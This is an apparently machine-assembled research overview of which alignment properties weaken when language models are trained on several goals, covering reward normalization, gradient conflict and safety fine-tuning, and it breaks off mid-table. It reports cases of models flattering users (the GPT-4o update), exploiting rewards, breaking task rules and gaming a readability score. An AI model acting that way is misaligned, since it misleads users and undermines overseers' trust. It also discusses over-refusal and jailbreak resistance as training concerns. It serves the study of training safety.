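# Which alignment properties erode first when a language model is trained on many goals at once

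## Training on several goals, and what counts as erosion

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers want its answers to be correct and useful as well as fluent. They also want it to refuse to help anyone planning harm and to indicate when it does not know something. They train for these goals in the same run or in quick succession, and progress on one goal can undo progress on another.

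An *alignment property* is a behaviour that developers want a model to keep whatever else it learns, such as honesty or refusing harmful requests. *Erosion* is a measurable weakening of an alignment property during training that had some other aim. For example, refusal has eroded if a model refuses fewer harmful requests after training on mathematics, but not if a developer deliberately trained it to stop refusing.

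### The training pipeline

Training starts with *pretraining*. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web, books and code, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is a number that grows as these predictions get worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, defines it using the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With the sign chosen so that smaller is better, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, 0.11 if it was 0.9, and zero if it was 1.

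The *gradient* is a list with one entry for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. In each training step, or update, every parameter is changed slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process then repeats with a new batch of text. All the examples in a batch share one update, so if the examples for one goal push a parameter up and those for another push it down, the parameter can still move only one way.

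A pretrained model can continue any text but is not much of an assistant until it goes through *post-training*. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data and the intermediate models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe three post-training stages for the version that reasons in writing before it answers.

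*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) comes first. It trains the model to imitate example answers, using much the same loss as pretraining. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 2.27 million examples, mostly of mathematics, code and precise instruction-following. About 4 per cent concerned safety. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a safety share of 0.9 per cent for a model about a hundred times larger.

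The next stage is preference training, which requires pairs of better and worse answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how well people would like an answer. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 uses DPO mainly to improve reasoning rather than to teach human values. In each of its reasoning pairs, the better answer comes from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model. A pipeline can therefore include a preference stage that doesn't train for honesty or restraint.

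The last stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A program checks the answer and sets the reward. In Olmo 3's training, a math answer earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and a reply to detailed instructions earns 1 only if it meets every constraint. Open-ended chat cannot be checked this way, so another language model grades it between 0 and 1. Some developers avoid using models as graders. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage in which every reward comes from a program, because noise from a reward model could otherwise dominate the gradient.

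In GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these pipelines, the model answers the same prompt several times, and training reinforces each answer according to its *advantage*, which is how much its reward exceeds the group's average. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because the advantage depends only on the rewards, a lucky guess in a confident tone and a careful answer that admits some doubt get the same advantage if both end in the right number.

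A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model from some point in training. A researcher can see when a property changed by running the same test on successive checkpoints. This requires developers to release intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three open model families with a checkpoint after each training stage: OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

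The order of stages varies more than this outline suggests. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts RLVR before a separate RLHF stage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes its successor, whose training combines the two stages and sends each sample to its own checker or reward model. For the Super model, NVIDIA then trains several specialist copies and distils them into one final model, which learns to match the specialists' token probabilities.

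### Goals combined, goals in turn, and goals that no reward measures

A property can weaken in three quite different situations, and papers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

One way to train on several goals is to combine them in a single update. A.X K2, for example, was trained on instruction following, human preference and tool use in every reinforcement-learning stage. A batch may mix prompts that serve different goals, or one answer may receive several scores that the developer adds up. Problems arise when one signal outweighs another. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together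 had probably weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The experience of two large projects suggests that developers should train goals together rather than separately. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports stable gains from training on 21 environments at once (an environment is a kind of task with its own scoring) and severe regressions on other benchmarks from training on one alone. The A.X K2 team found that a model trained on a single capability learned to exploit that capability's reward and got worse at behaviours not represented in that training stage. Most of this evidence concerns skills rather than alignment properties, but it suggests that including a goal in the mix protects it unless its weight is too small.

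When goals are trained one after another instead of together, the later training data may contain nothing that preserves the earlier goal. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training in reasoning weakened a model's safety, and that later safety training restored safety but weakened reasoning. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of models that act as agents, found that different tasks change the parameters in only partly compatible directions, so a new stage damages some earlier skills and improves others. NVIDIA saw something similar while distilling its specialist models. Some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, so the team trained the skills that peaked early first, then used a frozen copy of the model to preserve them while the slower ones improved.

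Finally, some properties are not measured by any reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), models worked on tasks under rules about what they were permitted to do, and breaking a rule could be advantageous. When permission was restricted, the untrained model finished the task within the rules in 72.9 per cent of attempts. The rate was 25.0 per cent after training that rewarded only the task, and 91.7 per cent when training also penalized violations, so following the rules was compatible with finishing the task.

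Leaving a property out of the reward does not always erode it. The reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 has no safety category, yet the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's safety score rose at every stage, from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 at the end of training. A likely reason for the difference is that breaking the rules earned reward in the constructed tasks, whereas a model gains nothing on a mathematics problem by being more willing to help with a crime. If so, whether an unmeasured property erodes depends on whether violating it earns reward.

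One pipeline can contain all three situations. A.X K2 adds safety as a goal only in its later reinforcement-learning stages. Before that, no reward measures the safety behavior the model has already learned. Once safety is added, it competes with the other goals in each update.

### The alignment tax, and the reverse question

Researchers first worried about the opposite loss, the *alignment tax*, which is capability that a model loses through alignment training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. An earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), compared models with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. With the prompt, small models wrote worse Python code, but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote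 better code. The tax was harder to avoid under RLHF. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the model forgot more of its earlier abilities as the reward rose. Of the remedies it compared, blending the parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise between raising the reward and keeping those abilities.

This report is mostly about the reverse effect, how training for skill and popularity changes a model's alignment properties. It can be measured with the same subtraction, using a property's score instead of the general score and the other training instead of safety training. Training for one alignment goal can also weaken another. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) tested four models and found that two interventions could raise their target value by similar amounts but shift the model's other values in very different patterns. A developer who measured only the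 target value would miss that difference.

### The properties and how researchers test them

| Property | Meaning | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The match between how confident a model is and how often it is right | Group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers |
| Abstention | Declining to answer because the model does not know or the question has no answer | Mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones and count how often the model declines each kind |
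| Truthfulness | Giving true answers, even where a popular falsehood is tempting | Ask questions that invite common misconceptions, as in the benchmark TruthfulQA |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy | Ask the same question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user and count the changed answers |
| Refusal | Declining a request because answering would be harmful | Send harmful requests, some of them in disguise, and count how often the model complies |
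| Over-refusal | Declining a harmless request | Send harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and count how often the model declines |

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. The usual summary, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by confidence and averages the size of this gap across the groups, weighting each group by its number of answers.

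Sycophancy and over-refusal are faults, so for them erosion means a rise. Several of the measures also mean little alone. A model that declines every request has a perfect refusal score and is useless, which is why the refusal and over-refusal tests belong together. Developers train with this in mind: Nemotron 3 Super has one environment to reduce over-refusal and another to resist jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions. Abstention needs the same pairing, since a model can score well on unanswerable questions by declining the answerable ones too. (Some papers call abstention "refusal". The two words have separate meanings here, because a model can lose one and keep the other.)

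The tests also cover less than the terms "sycophancy" and "honesty" do. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI counts validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy, and a test that plants wrong opinions in factual questions would miss most of that. A low score on TruthfulQA does not show whether a model has absorbed a falsehood or represents the truth internally and states something else. Only the second would be dishonest in the ordinary sense.

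### Four meanings of "first"

A property can erode "first" in at least four senses. It may erode earliest in training, show the largest relative drop, erode in the most models, or be the hardest to separate from learning the task. The invented figures below are percentages for one model at four checkpoints. The bottom row assumes the developer repeated the run on ten models.

| | Task score | Refusal of harmful requests | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
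|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 90 | 60 |
| Step 100 | 25 | 81 | 60 |
| Step 200 | 60 | 88 | 45 |
| Step 300 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Models in which the property fell | – | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Refusal falls first, dropping by step 100, when abstention has not yet changed. It also falls in more models, but it never loses more than a tenth of its starting value, while abstention loses half. Improving the task score without losing abstention is also harder. The step-300 checkpoint has the best task score with refusal intact, but no checkpoint has both a good task score and the original level of abstention.

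Which of these readings is most useful depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding when to halt a run needs to know when a property erodes, and someone choosing what to test on an unfamiliar model needs to know which properties erode in most models. Whether halting early would help at all depends on how closely the property is tied to the task.

The apparent timing and size of erosion also depend on how it is measured. A refusal rate of 90 per cent has a standard error of 3 points on a test of 100 questions, and about 1 point on a test of 1,000. A property tested with more questions can therefore seem to erode earlier, because smaller drops are detectable. The relative size of a change also depends on whether one counts refusals or compliance. If the refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 95 to 90 per cent, refusals drop by about a twentieth, but the model complies with twice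 as many requests.

Real measurements conflict in the same way. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code. These examples were deliberately bad, so this was not ordinary training on several goals. Truthfulness fell in 13 of their runs and a broader alignment score fell in 7. Truthfulness also tracked learning of the task more closely than the broader score did. Yet in the five runs where both fell, the broader score fell first in three.

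## How adding up rewards lets one goal drown out another

Developers often score a model's answers on several rewards, but GRPO needs a single advantage for each answer. How it combines the scores affects how much each goal counts.

The usual method starts with a group of answers to the same prompt. Each reward function scores every answer, and the algorithm adds up each answer's scores. It then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals are spread. The advantage of an answer is therefore

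*A* = (*R* − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

where *R* is the answer's total over all the rewards, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the answers in its group.

The invented scores below are for four answers to one risky question. The helpfulness reward runs from 0 to 10, and the safety reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
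|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1.10 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.55 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 | −1 | −0.55 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −1.10 |

The unsafe answer has the highest advantage, so training reinforces it most. Helpfulness dominates the total reward, even though nobody decided that it matters more than safety, because the helpfulness scores differ by up to 5 points and the safety scores by only 1.

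### The reward with the widest spread dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In their example, two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The variances (the squares, 1 and 25) add up to 26, so the total has a standard deviation of about 5.10. The first reward then has a correlation of 1/5.10, or 0.20, with the advantage, and the second has one of 0.98. If the algorithm normalizes each reward separately before adding them, both correlations become 0.71.

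The result is worse when the goals conflict. Suppose the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.5. By the theorem's general form, which includes covariances, the smaller reward then has a correlation of −0.33 with the advantage, so training tends to reinforce answers that do worse on that goal. Normalizing the rewards separately raises this correlation to 0.5. After separate normalization, the correlation can't be negative with two rewards, but it can with three or more. For example, a safety reward that had a correlation of −0.6 with both a thoroughness reward and a user-approval reward would be negatively correlated with the advantage even if all three were on the same scale.

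Ichihara and colleagues tested the effect by training three small models to translate English into Japanese. They rewarded accuracy, scored by BLEURT, and how easy the Japanese was to read, scored by jReadability. Under plain GRPO, readability scores rose and accuracy scores fell in all three models. The change was largest in a Llama model, whose readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Text without difficult Japanese words scores well on jReadability, and this model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was a simplified English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability.

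In a similar experiment with Chinese, the untrained Llama model wrote something other than Chinese 14.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 68.7 per cent after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after training with separate normalization. A large penalty for non-Chinese text cut the GRPO figure to 1.2 per cent, but a developer has to foresee the failure to write such a rule. Sampling more answers did not help. When the researchers raised the group size from two to six for one of the Japanese translation models, plain GRPO pushed readability higher and accuracy lower.

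### Normalizing each reward separately

Adding rewards before normalizing them also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second answer passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a gap of 1 and a gap of 2.

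Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately, adds the results and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.71, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41. For the four answers in the table above, this procedure gives −0.26, 0.84, −0.06 and −0.51. The unsafe answer drops below average, and the safe, fairly helpful one gets the highest advantage.

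Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, which requires a model to call the right software function in the right format. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent and GRPO 30.2 per cent. Format compliance was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. A version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation also keeps totals of 1 and 2 distinct, but its format compliance was zero.

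One mathematics experiment compared GRPO with GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. It rewarded models for answering correctly and for keeping answers to at most 4,000 tokens, which is easier. Under both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dipped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO, while under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4 per cent on AIME, a competition-mathematics test, before training. It scored 50.2 per cent after training with GRPO and 53.1 per cent after training with GDPO, so separate normalization reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

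Giving the easy goal less weight was an unreliable remedy. Cutting the length reward's weight to three-quarters or half of its original value hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. GDPO's AIME score then rose to 57.7 per cent, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

### Goals that models learn at different speeds

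The weight a goal needs may also change during training. *SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) trained a model on the same kind of tool-calling task and found that the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when the format reward had only begun to rise quickly. Once a reward levels off, the remaining differences between answers are mostly due to chance, but a fixed weight lets them keep influencing the updates.

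Stage-aware weighting (SAW), a method from He and colleagues, resets each reward's weight at every training step in proportion to the coefficient of variation of its scores (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A reward therefore loses weight as its scores become high and uniform. The gains were modest. On tool calling with the smaller of two models, SAW raised accuracy from 32.6 to 33.5 per cent when added to GRPO and from 33.8 to 34.0 per cent when added to GDPO. SAW adds less than 3 per cent to the time per training step, but He and colleagues tested it with only two rewards at a time.

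Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a more direct rule that lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. Correctness was higher than with GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, and the easier goals stayed near the levels they had already reached.

A drawback of such rules is that they give little weight to an alignment property the model already satisfies, and raise that weight only after some of the property has been lost. Suppose 99 per cent of answers pass a safety check and 50 per cent pass a correctness check. SAW would give safety about 9 per cent of the total weight, and the standard version of the rule from Wang and colleagues would give it about 2 per cent. If safety slipped to 90 per cent, its share would rise to 25 per cent under SAW and 17 per cent under the other rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their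 rule includes no requirement to preserve goals the model has already learned.

### Why an intact property sends no signal

Most of these experiments used rewards for accuracy, format, length or readability, not honesty or safety. Applying their results to alignment properties is therefore partly an inference, though it follows closely from the arithmetic of adding rewards.

If all eight answers in a group are safe, they have the same safety score. Subtracting the group's mean removes that score, so the advantages depend entirely on the other goals. A model that answers a prompt safely 99 per cent of the time will produce eight safe answers in 92 per cent of groups. If it answers safely only 90 per cent of the time, that falls to 43 per cent of groups. The safety reward therefore has almost no influence while the model is almost always safe, and gains influence only as unsafe answers become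 more common.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about actual safety rewards and adds a more serious case, in which every answer in a group is unsafe. The rewards are again all equal, so the advantage is zero. If the model completely loses a property on some kind of prompt, the reward for that property can no longer restore it.

Such uniform groups are common. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Coarse grading makes uniform groups more common. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to lay out presentation slides. About 30 per cent of groups had no spread in scores when another AI model graded the slides, compared with only 0.14 per cent when programs measured four aspects of the layout.

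A missing signal erodes a property only if something also pushes against that property. Under a plain sum, the strength of that push matters more than how rare failures are. In the four-answer example, safety adds 1 point. If unsafe answers are typically less than a point more helpful than safe ones, their totals are lower and training suppresses them whenever they appear. If they are typically more than a point more helpful, training reinforces them, however rare they are at first. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which was that new signals had weakened the one holding sycophancy in check.

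Many training runs have another safeguard, the KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. It applies even to behaviour that no reward measures. When Pan and colleagues removed the penalty, the total reward rose from 3.35 to 3.89, even though the model gradually abandoned most of the slide designs it had learned during SFT and fell back on a few conservative templates.

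### When normalization amplifies noise

Separate normalization makes rare failures count for more. If one answer in eight is unsafe, its normalized safety score is −2.47, while the seven safe answers get 0.35 each. This is a strong correction if the answer really is unsafe, but a good answer gets the same score if the grader mistakenly marks it unsafe.

Small random differences cause a similar problem. In an example from He and colleagues, one reward is nearly at its maximum and varies by chance by only 0.05 in either direction. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this into ±1.41, nearly as large as the real differences on the other reward, and the noise reverses the order of two answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the general pattern for GRPO, in which the minimum noise in the normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward on a prompt.

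*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that normalization helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and tightly clustered. In its experiment with a learned reward model, skipping the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. Noise is a particular risk for safety and honesty, because their scores often come from such models and will cluster tightly while the property is intact.

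As an alternative, Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and kept those values fixed. In translation, neither goal crowded out the other, which suggests that putting rewards on comparable scales matters more than recalculating the scales for every group. A fixed divisor also cannot shrink towards zero as a property becomes uniform. However, it may be wrong for new data, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that differences between kinds of text can make training unstable.

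GDPO has also had negative results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts at variants of it, none of which beat a baseline that put correctness first. It attributes two of the failures to a diluted reward signal and a third to conflict between the rewards. The fourth run had implementation problems and ran out of memory before learning anything. In *RVPO* (2026), Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra trained models on medical questions with 5 to 17 rewards per question. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the medical benchmark HealthBench fell from 0.192 at its best checkpoint to 0.022 at the end of training. Normalizing each reward separately was probably not the only cause, since the score also fell, from 0.213 to 0.035, with a version of GRPO that combined the rewards before normalizing.

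The same experiments show that a large weight may not protect a goal. Montero and colleagues multiplied each pass-or-fail score by its importance, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one, and then normalized. Normalization canceled these weights, so the essential and optional criteria had equal influence. In a single run with the weights applied after normalization, GDPO held its best score of 0.213 to the end. Weights still have an effect when the algorithm adds the rewards before normalizing, but *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that all the terms share one denominator, so changing the weight of one goal can also change the influence of the others.

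Even when goals are on equal scales and correctly weighted, a high score on one can make up for a failure on another. Montero and colleagues call this "constraint neglect". At their best checkpoints, the 7-billion-parameter models trained with GDPO averaged 43.1 per cent for communication quality but 12.3 per cent for completeness. Medical advice that reads well but leaves things out is closer to an honesty problem than a formatting error is. Montero and colleagues' method gives extra weight to whichever goals an answer does worst on. It raised the largest model's average final score from 0.042 to 0.217, though it can also magnify errors from an unreliable grader.

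### Experiments that used safety rewards

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test in *ORPG*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with one learned reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averaged the model's scores over three datasets.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (add, then normalize) | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO (normalize, then add) | 5.174 | 6.435 |

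The difference in harmlessness is smaller than the variation between training runs. On one of the datasets, harmlessness rose from 6.40 before training to 6.94 with either method, so adding the rewards did not drown it out there. The researchers had calibrated the rewards, which may have prevented this by removing most of the mismatch in scale. Harmlessness also had room to improve, so the experiment does not show what happens to a property that starts near its maximum.

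Other projects do not treat safety as just another term in the sum. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) makes safety the primary goal and helpfulness an auxiliary one when combining their advantages. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains conversational agents to act as caregivers, goes further. It gives any conversation with a safety violation a fixed negative advantage in place of its performance score, so good performance elsewhere cannot compensate. The penalty applies even when every conversation in the group contains a violation, where an ordinary GRPO safety reward gives no signal. When advantages vanish in this way, *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* instead trains on safe reference answers.

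When training rewards honesty, the outcome also depends on how often the model can earn that reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows this for models that can bluff.

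## When the gradients of two goals conflict

All the goals share one set of parameters, so a change that makes a model better at mathematics may also make it less likely to refuse a harmful request, even when every reward has a suitable weight. The problem affects supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, because both change the parameters along a gradient.

*Gradient conflict* occurs when a training step that improves one goal worsens another. The usual test is the inner product of the two goals' gradients, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If the inner product is negative, a small gradient descent step on one goal raises the other goal's loss. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives their *cosine similarity*, which depends only on direction. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles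 (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a task gradient of (4, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). Their inner product is −4 and their cosine is −0.71, so the goals conflict. A training step adds the gradients to get (3, 1) and subtracts a small multiple of this sum, say 0.01 times, from the parameters. Each loss then falls by about 0.01 times the inner product of its own gradient with (3, 1). That inner product is 12 for the task and −2 for safety, so the task loss falls by about 0.12 and the safety loss rises by about 0.02.

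One remedy is to remove the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

*g*′ = *g*(task) − [*g*(task) · *g*(safety) / |*g*(safety)|²] × *g*(safety)

Here the result is (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2), which is orthogonal to the safety gradient. A step along it therefore leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order, which is a good approximation when the step is so small that the gradients barely change. Adding the safety gradient back gives (1, 3). A step along this combined gradient lowers the safety loss by 0.02, but it lowers the task loss by only 0.04, a third of the reduction from the plain sum.

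When the two gradients conflict, the plain sum raises the safety loss only if the opposing part of the task gradient is longer than the safety gradient. In the example, these lengths are 2.83 and 1.41. If the task gradient were (1, 0), the cosine would be the same, but the plain sum would be (0, 1), which lowers the safety loss. An intact property is at a disadvantage, as it is when rewards are added up, because its loss is low and a low loss usually comes with a short gradient.

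### Gradient surgery

One correction for conflicting gradients comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, such as recognizing objects and estimating depth. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds them. In their account, conflict does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other more, than expected from the gradients. They did not consider conflict harmful in itself, since a step along the average gradient still lowers the combined loss. On multi-task reinforcement-learning problems, they reported absolute improvements of more than 30 per cent.

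Later work questioned whether such corrections were worth using. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and relies on a random projection order, so removing the conflicting part may not always be right. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) found that simply adding the losses, with standard regularization, matched or beat more complex methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar result for well-chosen weighted sums and warned that poorly tuned baselines can create the illusion of large gains.

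*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language-model safety, for the case where a company fine-tunes its model on customers' data, some of which may be deliberately harmful. At each step, SafeGrad computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from a set of 100 trusted safety examples. If the two conflict, it projects only the customer's gradient.

The safety gradient and the customer's gradient conflicted more when more of the customer's data was harmful. The cosine between them was 0.02 when the data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. These values are small. At a cosine of −0.05, training on their plain sum would raise the safety loss only if the customer's gradient were more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient.

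Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on a sentiment task with 5 to 25 per cent harmful examples mixed in. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to an average of 49.4 per cent of harmful test prompts. SafeGrad cut this to 4.0 per cent, while task accuracy fell only from 94.3 to 93.7 per cent. However, SafeGrad needed more computing resources. In one comparison, memory use multiplied by running time rose from 7.3 to 27.7 gigabyte-hours.

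The projection accounts for only part of SafeGrad's benefit. SafeGrad also trains the model to match its original token probabilities on the safety prompts, which requires running a second copy of the model. With 20 per cent harmful data, replacing this matching with training on ordinary refusal examples raised the unsafe rate from 4.4 to 11.7 per cent and used about half as much compute. Mixing the 100 safety examples into the customer's data without projection gave an unsafe rate of 32.7 per cent. That comparison may still overstate the projection's benefit, because SafeGrad uses a batch of safety examples at every step, whereas they make up only about 9 per cent of the mixed data.

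Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, also found conflict when the customer data was harmless. Their safety goal is more demanding because the model must refuse harmful requests even with the neurons that best distinguish them switched off. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on the sentiment task, the safety and task gradients conflicted in a large fraction of steps. A likely reason this differs from SafeGrad is that an ordinary aligned model already refuses well but has never had to refuse without those neurons.

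NeuronGuard projects only one of the two conflicting gradients, chosen at random. The table shows each rule applied to the earlier example, again with steps of 0.01 times the combined gradient.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| SafeGrad | (1, 3) | −0.04 | −0.02 |
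| NeuronGuard, projecting the task gradient | (1, 3) | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| NeuronGuard, projecting the safety gradient | (4, 1) | −0.16 | +0.03 |

Random choice is meant to avoid favouring either goal. In this example, however, the safety loss rises by 0.005 on average because the task gradient is longer, so projection does not guarantee that both goals improve. The outcome depends on which gradient the developer corrects, and SafeGrad's choice gives safety priority.

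In NeuronGuard's experiment, leaving the gradient conflict unresolved hurt both task accuracy and safety. With random projection, the model's accuracy on the sentiment task was 0.92, where guessing would score about 0.5, and the strongest attack succeeded 4 per cent of the time. Projecting both gradients gave 0.66 and 22 per cent, and using no projection gave 0.59 and 80 per cent. The version without projection weighted both losses equally, though, so the experiment does not show whether a better-tuned weighting would have done as well.

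The same approach works with preference data. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies a conflict-averse update to several preference losses at once, using weights that the developer sets. It reports better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than earlier methods that also use no reward model.

### Interference among helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

Alignment goals can also interfere with each other. In *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared models tuned separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The table shows their results for H³Fusion, an earlier method they used as a baseline. The win rate is the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer, and the honesty score combines truthfulness with informativeness. All figures are percentages.

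| Tuned for | Win rate | Unsafe answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 13.8 | 42.0 | 18.8 |
| Helpfulness | 66.5 | 46.0 | 26.9 |
| Harmlessness | 59.9 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Honesty | 6.8 | 3.2 | 41.1 |

Most of the side effects were good, but tuning for honesty halved the win rate, and tuning for helpfulness made unsafe answers slightly more common. Honesty tuning even reduced unsafe answers far more than harmlessness tuning did, possibly because answers with little useful content are also less likely to be harmful.

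The harm was also avoidable. Kashyap and colleagues' method, AlignX, adds a prompt describing the desired property to the training examples. With a Llama 2 model, tuning for any one of the three properties then improved all three scores. The starting scores also differed from H³Fusion's, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that interference depends heavily on the training data and prompts. The results measure behaviour rather than gradients, so they cannot show that gradient conflict was the cause.

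Interference can begin before the language model is trained, in the reward model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. Models trained on both goals often did worse than models trained on one. Neurons associated with one goal often suppressed the other, and a substantial fraction of neurons served both. A language model trained with such a reward model would learn the reward model's errors even if the language model's own gradients never conflicted.

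### Why reinforcement learning interferes less

How much the goals interfere also depends on the training method. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, code and logic. They compared SFT with GRPO, with the tasks either mixed together or trained in successive stages. The last column is the average relative change from the base model, and the other columns are accuracy in per cent.

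| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 | – |
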